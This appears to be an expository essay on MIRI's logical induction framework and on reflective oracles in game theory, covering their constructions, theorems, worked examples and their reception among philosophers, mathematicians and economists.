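Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended coherence with the Dutch book argument. If your degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookie can offer you bets that you consider fair but that together are certain to lose you money. But the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookie can guarantee your loss just by knowing a logical fact that you don't. Suppose you pay 10 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if a distant digit of pi is a 7, and the bookie has already computed that it is a 3. You are certain to lose, but it seems harsh to call you irrational.

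In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that a logical implication should constrain a person's probabilities only once they have recognized it. This allows for logical ignorance but gives little guidance on what to believe before then. Someone who hasn't yet noticed that a digit can have only one value could assign 90% probability to each of the ten possible values.

Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet the explanation counted in favor of general relativity. Bayes' theorem doesn't allow this, because evidence that already has probability 1 can't raise the probability of anything. Garber answered that scientists had learned the logical fact that the theory entails the evidence. He treated such entailments as extra basic statements with their own probabilities.

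David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave a numerical example in the discussion under Yuan's post. You have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. If you had assigned a 10% probability to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

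Garber's reasoner can be unsure of particular entailments but must still be perfect at the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Eells found faults in both Garber's argument and Hacking's. Haim Gaifman's 1964 work is the usual basis for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. In a 2004 paper, he considered reasoners with limited deductive resources, and required coherence only within a finite set of sentences and only as far as those resources reach. None of these proposals included an algorithm that assigns a probability to every arithmetical sentence and improves its answers the longer it runs.

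### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the Dutch book and restricted the bookie's computing power. Their definitions describe an imaginary stock market:

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. ℙ*ₙ*(φ) is the price on day *n* of a share in the sentence φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.
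- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, D*ₙ* contains every theorem that has a proof in PA of at most *n* characters.
- A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day *n* lists how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, and each number is a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's.
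- A trader is *efficiently computable* if some algorithm can write out the strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*.

We value a trader's holdings on day *n* in every *world* consistent with D*ₙ*, meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D*ₙ* true. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all such worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit, so she can make unlimited gains while risking a limited sum.

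The logical induction criterion is then:

No efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to the deductive process.

A market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

Valuing shares across worlds matters because many sentences are never settled. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove either one. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process contains "φ or ψ", her shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so she has gained at least $5 even though neither sentence will ever pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays out on a sentence when someone proves it. Prices in that market would reflect only whether a sentence is provable. Valuing shares across worlds means that even unprovable sentences can have positive prices,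 and that the prices of a sentence and its negation must add up to $1 in the long run.

### A mispriced run of digits

The digits of π illustrate how traders push a price toward a frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position Ack(*n*, *n*), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. They don't use the digit at position *n* because a polynomial-time trader can compute it by day *n*. Assume that no trader can predict the digits at the Ackermann positions and that a tenth of them are 7s. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that each digit becomes known before trading in the next one begins.

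Each day, traders can buy and sell a share that pays $1 if that day's digit is a 7. An optimist with $99 thinks the share is worth 25 cents. A skeptic with $1 thinks it is worth 10 cents. Each of them orders a number of shares equal to her money times the gap between her estimate and the price *p*. The optimist's purchases match the skeptic's sales when

99(0.25 − *p*) = 1(*p* − 0.10),

which gives a price of 24.85 cents.

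At that price the skeptic sells 0.1485 of a share and takes in 3.7 cents. Nine times out of ten she keeps the money, and one time out of ten she has to pay out 14.85 cents. Her average profit is therefore about 2.2 cents a day, or 2.2% of her money, and the optimist loses the same amount. The price is the average of the two estimates weighted by each trader's money, so it falls as money passes to the skeptic. If luck evens out, it moves roughly like this:

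| Digits settled | Skeptic's share of the money | Price of "this digit is a 7" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 24.85 cents |
| 250 | 50% | 17.5 cents |
| 700 | 90% | 11.5 cents |
| 4,800 | 99% | 10.15 cents |

The skeptic's profits shrink to nothing as the price approaches 10 cents, and she can never win more than the optimist's $99. If the price fell below 10 cents, a buyer could profit in the same way.

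In the general setting a digit may take far longer to settle, and the skeptic has to limit her open bets because in some worlds she loses all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price still converges. If an efficiently computable sequence of decidable statements is pseudorandom with frequency *p*, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches *p*. Pseudorandom here means roughly that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence whose statements are true with a different frequency. The digits of π are only assumed to meet this condition, since nobody has proved even that a tenth of them are 7s.

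### How the algorithm sets its prices

A logical inductor has to withstand every efficiently computable trader at once, and the traders' orders depend on the prices it sets. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys one share if the price is below 50 cents, and sells one otherwise, would make money at any price. To rule out such traders, the definition requires orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do nothing at some price in between.

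To find prices for many sentences together, Garrabrant and colleagues start from any list of prices and adjust each one by the number of shares the trader would order:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ ordered)).

This rule is a continuous map from a cube of possible prices to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, the trader orders no shares of φ, buys them at $1, or sells them at $0. None of these can earn a profit in any world. For example, if a trader orders 10(0.5 − *p*) shares of the paradoxical sentence, the fixed point is 50 cents.

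The full algorithm has three parts:

1. *MarketMaker* searches for rational prices close enough to the fixed point that a given trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. Her gains over all days then stay below $1.
2. *Budgeter* scales down a trader's orders so that she can't lose more than a set number of dollars, *b*, in any world that is still possible.
3. *TradingFirm* runs through a list of all efficiently computable traders and combines them into one. It gives trader number *k* with budget *b* the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.

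If any trader on the list exploited the market, the firm would exploit it too. MarketMaker sets prices that the firm cannot exploit, so no trader on the list can exploit them either.

The fixed-point step in logical induction closely resembles an earlier result in statistics. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer showed that a forecaster can always choose probabilities that prevent a given continuous betting strategy from winning anything, a method they called defensive forecasting. Garrabrant and colleagues mention another precursor, a 2012 learning algorithm by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock in which simulated bettors trade on events. Logical induction extends these methods to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the market itself.

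The algorithm is computable but too slow to use in practice. MarketMaker finds its prices by trying one finite list of prices after another. Budgeter checks every possible combination of truth values for the sentences traded so far, and 100 unrelated sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations.

The weights are also a problem. Under the construction, the firm's members can lose at most $2 in total after weighting, and the firm as a whole gains less than $1. Trader number *k* with budget *b* can therefore win at most 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. This limits how long the market can keep making the same mistake, but for trader number 100 with a budget of $1, the bound is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If she earned 15 cents a day from overpriced digits, the bound would allow the mispricing to last for some 5 × 10³¹ days. Prices might improve much sooner, but the construction doesn't guarantee it. Garrabrant and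 colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Theorems without a timetable

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and its algorithm has the first 12. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm for only two, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and proved that the other ten follow. They take this as evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as the many consequences of the original Dutch book argument support probability theory.

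The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are coherent, so every theorem has a limiting price of $1. The market is thus logically omniscient in the limit, though not on any given day.

The prices can also become accurate long before proofs are found. For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, however hard they are to prove, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproven formula after checking enough of the earlier ones. They call this learning "in a timely manner", but their definition only requires that the error eventually stay as small as you like, and it sets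 no limit on how long that takes.

Under the calibration theorem, the proportion of true statements among those the market prices at around 80 cents tends to 80%, provided that the proportion converges. It may not converge. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the parity of one unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true or false. The right price for each statement is 50 cents. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true, and if the next block is false, the proportion drops to 10% or less. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the right value. Prices are free of detectable bias in a stronger sense on subsequences where earlier answers arrive before the next prediction is due.

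The previous section showed that PA can't prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy. A logical inductor has a probabilistic substitute called self-trust. Roughly, its current probability of φ, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 95%, approaches at least 95%. Its prices for statements about its own prices also become accurate. For sentences of the form "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents", the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. An exact version of self-trust would be false for such sentences, so the theorem uses a blurred threshold instead of a sharp one. Like the others, the theorem holds only in the long run, and it doesn't specify how an agent should act on its beliefs.

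Logical induction doesn't meet Gaifman's condition that belief in a universal statement should approach certainty as a reasoner sees more of its instances confirmed. No computable method can meet this condition and also be coherent in the limit. A logical inductor based on PA comes to expect, for any computable function *f*, that no proof of up to *f*(*n*) symbols will contain a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to PA being consistent always stays below 1, because PA can't prove its own consistency. The algorithm is also inefficient and can't direct its effort toward the questions that matter for a decision.

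A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on a finite number of days, which is the most awkward theorem for anyone who wants to apply the others. We could set all its prices on day 23 to zero, or ruin its first 10¹⁰⁰ days, and it would still meet the criterion. The criterion alone therefore can't imply any date by which the prices will be good. A useful bound would have to come from a particular algorithm, and the guarantee for the only one in the paper is as poor as the calculation above suggests.

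### Interest from computer scientists

The best-known endorsement of logical induction came from machine learning. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. According to Soares (2016), twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them from outside Open Philanthropy, had assessed recent MIRI papers for that decision. In 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) cites as a main reason a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed researcher whom the machine learning community regarded as outstanding.

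The review was important to MIRI, but it is little evidence of how logicians or philosophers received the work, because it was the opinion of one person who was already interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It said that it was still skeptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, and that it wouldn't normally make a grant of this size based on one review. But it now saw a greater chance that MIRI's unusual approach could be extremely valuable.

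*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of logical induction by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), passed peer review at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge that attracts computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers. The venue suited the subject, but acceptance shows only that reviewers thought the work sound and interesting. Garriga Alonso's seminar *Logical Induction* (2018) brought the theory to Cambridge University's engineering department, but the web address of his slides belongs to a site on value alignment, so this too was interest from inside the field.

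The most substantial extension is "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality", which Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer presented at the same conference in 2023. It addresses the gap that Garrabrant and colleagues had acknowledged, the lack of any account of decisions. An agent faces a series of decision problems and considers efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts its reward. Roughly, a rational agent must test every hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. Such an agent learns to value a ticket on an unpredictable digit of π at its average payoff, as the market does. The three also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can settle on when playing against one another.

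That result belongs to game theory as much as to alignment, and Conitzer is an established researcher in economics and computation. But the group isn't fully independent, because Demski worked at MIRI and Garrabrant and colleagues had used his 2012 framework. The paper also defines a new criterion for choices rather than applying the 2016 theorems to an existing problem.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* gives the strongest praise. It restates the theory under the name "Garrabrant induction" and calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. It then proposes an alternative in which people bet on hard statements through options, or through a game between a player who tries to verify the statement and one who tries to falsify it. The paper uses the 2016 criterion as a standard of comparison, which is a deeper use than a passing citation.

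### A discussion among mathematicians

Yuan posted about the paper within days on the *n-Category Café*, a blog widely read by category theorists and mathematical logicians. He was enthusiastic and hoped the theory would get more attention from mathematicians. He speculated that it might clarify informal probabilistic arguments, such as John Conway and Kent Boklan's case that nobody will find another Fermat prime. Much of the early blogging about logical induction came from people who already knew MIRI's work, so the replies are more informative than the post.

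Corfield was disappointed. Following the mathematician George Pólya, he thinks mathematicians' hunches come mainly from analogy. Leonhard Euler, for example, found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating (sin *x*)/*x* as if it were a polynomial, long before there was a theory to justify doing so. Corfield wanted to know what makes such a resemblance a good reason for belief, and noted that the paper seemed to offer very little on how to direct attention to a particular conjecture.

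Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the five researchers behind the paper, replied that a logical inductor does detect analogies in one sense. If two efficiently computable sequences contain statements that are hard to decide, but corresponding statements are usually true or false together, the market's prices for those statements will come to agree, except where it has found a better way to predict. And if an efficient algorithm can imitate a procedure mathematicians use to make good guesses, a trader can bet on those guesses and force the prices to be at least as accurate.

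The logician and category theorist Michael Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically", but he doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists of statements that an efficient program could write out. Benson-Tilsen agreed. Yuan gave Corfield a different answer, distinguishing how mathematicians actually think from how an ideal but limited mathematician should think. That is a fair defense of the paper's aim, but in making it Yuan concedes that the paper can't be used to decide how much to believe a conjecture today.

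Later work from the alignment field comes closer to what Corfield was asking for, using a formalism that, unlike logical induction, needs no traders. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. It treats two quantities as independent until an argument shows that they are correlated. Conway and Boklan's reasoning about Fermat primes is of this general type. Christiano and his coauthors left open whether an estimator with all the properties they want exists.

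### Philosophers who returned to Hacking

Formal epistemologists kept working on logical omniscience after 2016, some of them starting from work other than logical induction. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops a version of Bayesianism that permits logical ignorance, based on Hacking's 1967 proposal. He sets out norms for a logically ignorant person's beliefs at a given time and explains how she should revise them when she learns a logical fact.

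Skipper and Bjerring write in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*) that "we still lack a satisfying way to avoid logical omniscience within a Bayesian framework". In their view, some proposals replace omniscience with another logical idealization and others give up logical competence altogether. Their paper came out several years after logical induction, so either they didn't know of the theory or they didn't count it as a satisfying Bayesian solution.

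David Wolpert and the philosopher David Kinney start from a model of mathematicians as a random process that generates questions and answers. They count a reasoner as calibrated if its answers match those the mathematical community would reach in the long run. Calibration matters in logical induction too, but Wolpert and Kinney's theory has no market or traders.

None of these three projects relies on a theorem from logical induction. Three is too few to show that philosophers ignored the theory, and a full count of citations might find some who engaged with it closely. But the projects show that researchers could still treat the problem as open, and propose new foundations for it, after Garrabrant and colleagues published theirs.

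Publication habits may explain part of this. The full version of *Logical Induction* is well over a hundred pages long, and MIRI's page for it still lists it as a preprint, though the page may be out of date. Philosophers who follow their own journals could easily have missed it.

It is probably more important that Pettigrew is asking a different question. He wants norms for what a person may believe at a particular time, and the logical induction criterion provides none, since it permits any beliefs on any finite number of days. A philosopher could therefore accept every theorem in the paper and still have no answer to that question. Corfield's complaint is similar. He wanted reasons for believing a particular conjecture, but the theorems are about infinite sequences.

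### Foreseen, admired and little used

Garrabrant and colleagues foresaw that philosophers would use "Logical Induction". They wrote it as an answer to Good, Hacking, Eells and others, and reviewed that literature at length. MIRI also had alignment in mind, and in its autumn 2016 fundraiser it listed the result among recent developments in its work on making smarter-than-human AI beneficial.

Logical induction has few independent users. The people who took the theory furthest included a MIRI researcher, and the most important endorsement came from someone interested in AI safety. Shulman and Corfield were independent, but they discussed the theory without adopting it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* treats it mainly as a framework to improve on.

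Logical induction does well on the third question, whether the formalism does things that older tools could not. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive probability distribution over logical sentences in 2013, but no algorithm can approximate it. Demski's 2012 method was computable and coherent in the limit, but it could not learn patterns before they were proved. The fixed-point step and the betting market both had precedents, but nobody had derived so many of the listed properties from one condition or shown that a computable method could have them all.

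People outside agent foundations had already posed the problem of uncertainty about logic, but logical induction solves only part of it. It shows that a computable reasoner with such uncertainty can still become coherent, calibrated and confident in its own future beliefs. It doesn't show how confident a person with limited time should be now, the question Hacking raised in 1967 and Pettigrew was still working on in 2020.

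## Reflective oracles in game theory, and reflection in a proof assistant

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own prices because a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. Reflective oracles apply a similar idea to players who try to predict one another.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can predict the other correctly from its source code. If player 1 shows heads, player 2 foresees this and shows tails. But then player 1 would have foreseen the tails and shown tails too. No pair of actions is consistent with both predictions.

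Ken Binmore pointed out in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, doesn't help, because it can't in general predict players who consult the oracle themselves.

Game theorists avoid the problem with mixed strategies, or probabilities over actions. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. But classical game theory treats players as special objects, specified separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players who are ordinary programs inside their environment, like Emmy in *Embedded Agency*, and who still reach the mixed equilibrium.

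### An oracle that may answer at random

The programs in their theory can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A query consists of a program M and a fraction *p*, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle is reflective if, for every query about a program that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1:

- O answers 1 when M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*;
- O answers 0 when M returns 1 with probability less than *p*.

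If the probability is exactly *p*, O may give either answer or randomize between them. M can consult O, so some of these conditions concern O's own behavior.

The oracle needs randomness because a program could otherwise contradict it. Suppose a program asks O whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns the opposite of O's answer. If O always answers 1, the program always returns 0, and if O always answers 0, the program always returns 1, so O is wrong either way. O is consistent only if it answers 1 half the time. The program then returns 1 with probability 1/2, which is the one case in which O may randomize.

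A stronger version of the definition covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. O must answer 1 for any *p* below 0.3 and 0 for any *p* above 0.5. Between those values the definition allows either answer, so O in effect assigns an output to the runs that never stop.

### Matching pennies, worked through

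To choose between heads and tails, a player writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(expected payoff of heads − expected payoff of tails + 1) / 2.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that E returns 1 exceeds 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is 1. E has to run the opponent's program, but that program only queries the oracle once and stops, so there is no infinite regress.

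Let *x* be the probability that player 1 shows heads and *y* the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 expects a payoff of *y* from heads and 1 − *y* from tails, so his E returns 1 with probability *y*. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so his E returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

If *y* were above 1/2, the oracle would make player 1 always show heads. Then 1 − *x* would be 0, and the oracle would make player 2 always show tails, so *y* would be 0, which is a contradiction. If *y* were below 1/2, player 1 would always show tails and player 2 would always show heads, so *y* would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So *y* is 1/2. The same reasoning gives *x* = 1/2, because any other value would push *y* to 0 or 1. Both players therefore follow the mixed equilibrium, although neither set out to randomize. The randomness comes from the oracle, because the probabilities it compares are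 exactly tied.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in any game. They also prove that for every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. For example, if two drivers must keep to the same side of the road to avoid a collision, one oracle leads both to keep left and another leads both to keep right. The drivers coordinate because they consult the same oracle, an assumption that is harder to defend in the learning problem below.

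### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof describes a candidate oracle by two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other gives, for each program, the probability that it returns 1. A rule then revises both lists:

1. For a query (M, *p*), compare M's current entry with *p*. If the entry is higher, the revised answer is 1, and if it is lower, the revised answer is 0. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
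2. For a program, look at its first step. After an ordinary step, the revised entry is the current entry of whatever computation remains. For a coin toss or a call to the oracle, it is the average over the two possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. If the program halts, the entry is its output.

A pair of lists describes a reflective oracle if revision can leave it unchanged. To show that such a pair exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem requires the set of allowed revisions to be convex, so if the rule allows two numbers, it must also allow every number between them. The set meets this condition because the oracle may randomize at a tie. If the oracle had to give a definite 0 or 1, the set would have a gap and the proof would fail. No proof could work in that case, because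 the program that contradicts the oracle shows that such an oracle can't exist.

John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, and the two results are closely connected. Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers to a suitable finite set of *n* queries about programs that consult the oracle at most B times. The game has *n*(2B + 1) players with two actions each, so ten queries with B = 3 would need 70 players.

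This first proof gave no method for finding an oracle in general, but Leike and colleagues supplied one in 2016. At stage *k*, their algorithm assigns the first *k* queries answer probabilities in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ and runs the programs for *k* steps to look for contradictions. If it can't refine an assignment, it backtracks. The answers eventually settle, so the oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate it better and better but can't determine how close each approximation is.

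### The grain of truth problem and Nachbar's four conditions

In the games so far, the players had access to one another's programs. Learning about an unknown opponent is harder. Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem guarantees an approximate Nash equilibrium only if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that contains a best response for any player whose beliefs range over the class.

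Without the words "reasonably large", the problem is trivial. We could take any Nash equilibrium and let each player's class contain only that player's equilibrium strategy, so everyone would already know the answer and have nothing to learn. Economists supplied the condition and most of the results about its difficulty, and Marcus Hutter included the search for a large class in a 2009 list of open problems in the theory of intelligence. However, there is no agreed definition of "reasonably large".

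The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 why large classes are hard to find. As Wyeth and colleagues restate his results, they apply to repeated games like matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a player would gain from seeing his opponent's move first. In such games, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
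- The class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as exchanging heads and tails.
- For every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomized strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has an approximately best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see if player 1 uses a deterministic strategy. Player 2 could then use a simple modification of that strategy that always shows the opposite coin, so that player 1 loses every round. The second condition implies that this modification is in the class, and the first implies that player 1 eventually learns to predict it. If he is responding well, he should then match the predicted coin and start to win, which contradicts his losing every round. The third condition, known as purity, extends this argument to players who randomize.

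### A class that contains its own best responses

The solution from 2016 and 2025 fixes one reflective oracle O and covers every strategy that can be carried out by a program that tosses coins and queries O. This includes all computable strategies.

Some programs in the list never halt on some histories, so they don't define a complete strategy. For each possible action, one can instead search for the value of *p* at which the oracle O's answer changes from 1 to 0, and use that value as the action's probability. Every program then yields a complete strategy, and a computer can list all of these strategies.

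Wyeth and colleagues then combine these strategies into one that represents a player's uncertainty about his opponent. For each strategy in the class, the combined strategy gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the original gives it. The fraction depends on the original strategy but not on the length of the sequence, so a player with these beliefs will learn to predict any opponent from the class. The researchers also show that a program with access to O can carry out the combined strategy, so that strategy belongs to the class too.

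His best response must also be in the class. A program with access to O can compute each action's expected value to any precision, but if it compared two equal values this way it would run forever, because no number of decimal places can show that they are identical. Instead, it asks the oracle, using the same formula as in matching pennies. If one action is worth 0.7 and the other 0.6, the query is about a program that returns 1 with probability 0.55, and the oracle's answer selects the first action. If the values are equal, the answer may select either action, and both are optimal.

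Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the class because the class violates purity. One strategy, at each time *t*, queries the oracle for the more likely action of the *t*-th program on the list, then takes the opposite action. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so at the time step matching its position, it takes an action to which this contrary strategy gives probability zero. No deterministic strategy in the class can therefore shadow the contrary one forever.

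Foster and Young's 2001 result is a more serious challenge. They perturb the players' payoffs by small random amounts, so that the two actions in matching pennies almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, and without randomizing they can't both predict correctly and respond well. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their framework doesn't allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle determines how non-halting programs would have behaved, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This reply is valid, but it means the equilibrium depends on the oracle giving players beliefs that make the actions exactly equal.

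Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper gave no proof of this and never constructed the class of strategies it needed. It also mistakenly said that all players must know the others are Bayesian. Their 2025 paper supplies the construction and the proof. In a computable repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players with these beliefs almost surely end up playing almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they play matching pennies and care mostly about the current round, they eventually show heads about half the time.

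### Players who don't know the game

Convergence can fail if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players play matching pennies without knowing the game or even that they have an opponent. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three. He could win every round by always showing heads, but his prior makes him almost certain that any departure from his routine will end all reward forever. Player 2 has a similar belief about his own routine. Neither player ever tests his belief, so they never approach an equilibrium, even though each gives the truth positive prior probability.

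Thompson sampling solves this problem. A player who uses it draws one hypothesis at random from his current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This makes him explore enough to learn that his fears are unfounded. If all players use Thompson sampling over the class of environments built from O, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing an approximately best response approaches 1. The 2016 paper leaves the proofs of its multi-agent results to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

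This is the most general theorem of the group, but it departs from Kalai and Lehrer's setting. A player who maximizes expected utility under his own beliefs wouldn't explore in this way if he thought it was dangerous. The guarantee covers only situations that arise in play, because players can't learn how others would have reacted to moves nobody made.

### Solved or still open

Kosoy and Pathak wrote in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) that the problem "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles". They cite both the 2016 and the 2025 papers. They study robust bandits, another way to learn when realizability fails.

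They ask for a "general and natural" class of strategies that contains its own learner, meaning a strategy with low regret against every member of the class. Regret is the reward a player loses by not knowing the opponent's strategy in advance. Their introduction doesn't explain why the oracle solutions fall short. They probably don't consider those solutions too narrow, since the oracle-based class contains every computable strategy.

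The word "natural" is easier to doubt, because the class is defined only relative to a particular oracle, and all the players have to use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, writing that it is "hard to see" how the assumption of a shared oracle can be justified. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also leave open how central reflective oracles are among the possible solutions.

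Speed may be another objection. Kosoy and Pathak look for learners that run in polynomial time and whose regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. The oracle results show that play will eventually be close to equilibrium, but they give no such rate, and approximating the oracle takes an additional, unknown amount of time.

If the proofs are correct, the 2025 result solves the problem that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem left open. The class is large, the players' beliefs are consistent, and the theorem's conditions hold. Kalai and Lehrer didn't ask for an efficient algorithm. But nobody has found a class that separate learners could adopt without sharing an oracle, and whose members they could learn to predict in a reasonable time. Such a class is probably closer to what Kosoy and Pathak want, and it is what would matter for real players. Both sides can be right because "reasonably large" and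 "general and natural" are different standards, and neither has a mathematical definition.

### An alternative from Google

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, take the first side in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They call reflective oracles a "landmark" construction and credit the 2016 and 2025 papers with solving the grain of truth problem for "decoupled" agents, which treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict.

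Agents in the Google theory predict their own actions along with everything else, so their beliefs cover a universe that includes themselves. This changes what counts as rational, for example when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Players in Fallenstein and colleagues' theory consider what each action would cause while holding the opponent's choice fixed, so they defect. An agent in the Google theory treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do, so it cooperates. With a suitable grain of truth, such agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to itself.

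These agents need a new grain of truth result, because each must give positive probability to a universe in which it and the others all reason in this way. Meulemans and colleagues obtain it with the Reflective Universal Inductor, a prediction method that can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents who use the same method. They present it as an alternative to reflective oracles, so their work is evidence that the oracle papers identified an important problem and showed that it could be solved, but weaker evidence that the oracle itself is a useful tool.

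### How far the oracle traveled

Fallenstein and colleagues intended reflective oracles for game theory from the start. Their paper's subtitle is *A Foundation for Classical Game Theory*, and they mention smarter-than-human AI only briefly, as one reason to study agents that are part of their environment. They didn't discuss the grain of truth problem, but they proposed extending the oracle to learners who predict an environment that contains them. The later solution to the problem follows that suggestion fairly directly.

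The people who carried it out were also close to the original group. Leike was at the Australian National University in 2016, but his two coauthors had helped invent the oracle. Cole Wyeth came to the subject later, and his coauthors include Leike, Taylor and Hutter. Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to fill a gap in a 2023 theory of an agent that predicts its own actions instead of planning them. That theory assumed a class of strategies containing the agent's own but did not construct one. Here the oracle was applied to a problem that others had posed, although Hutter worked on both papers. He also coauthored the Google paper, whose other authors seem to be the most independent of the original group so far. None of these later papers comes from the economists who first studied the game theory problem.

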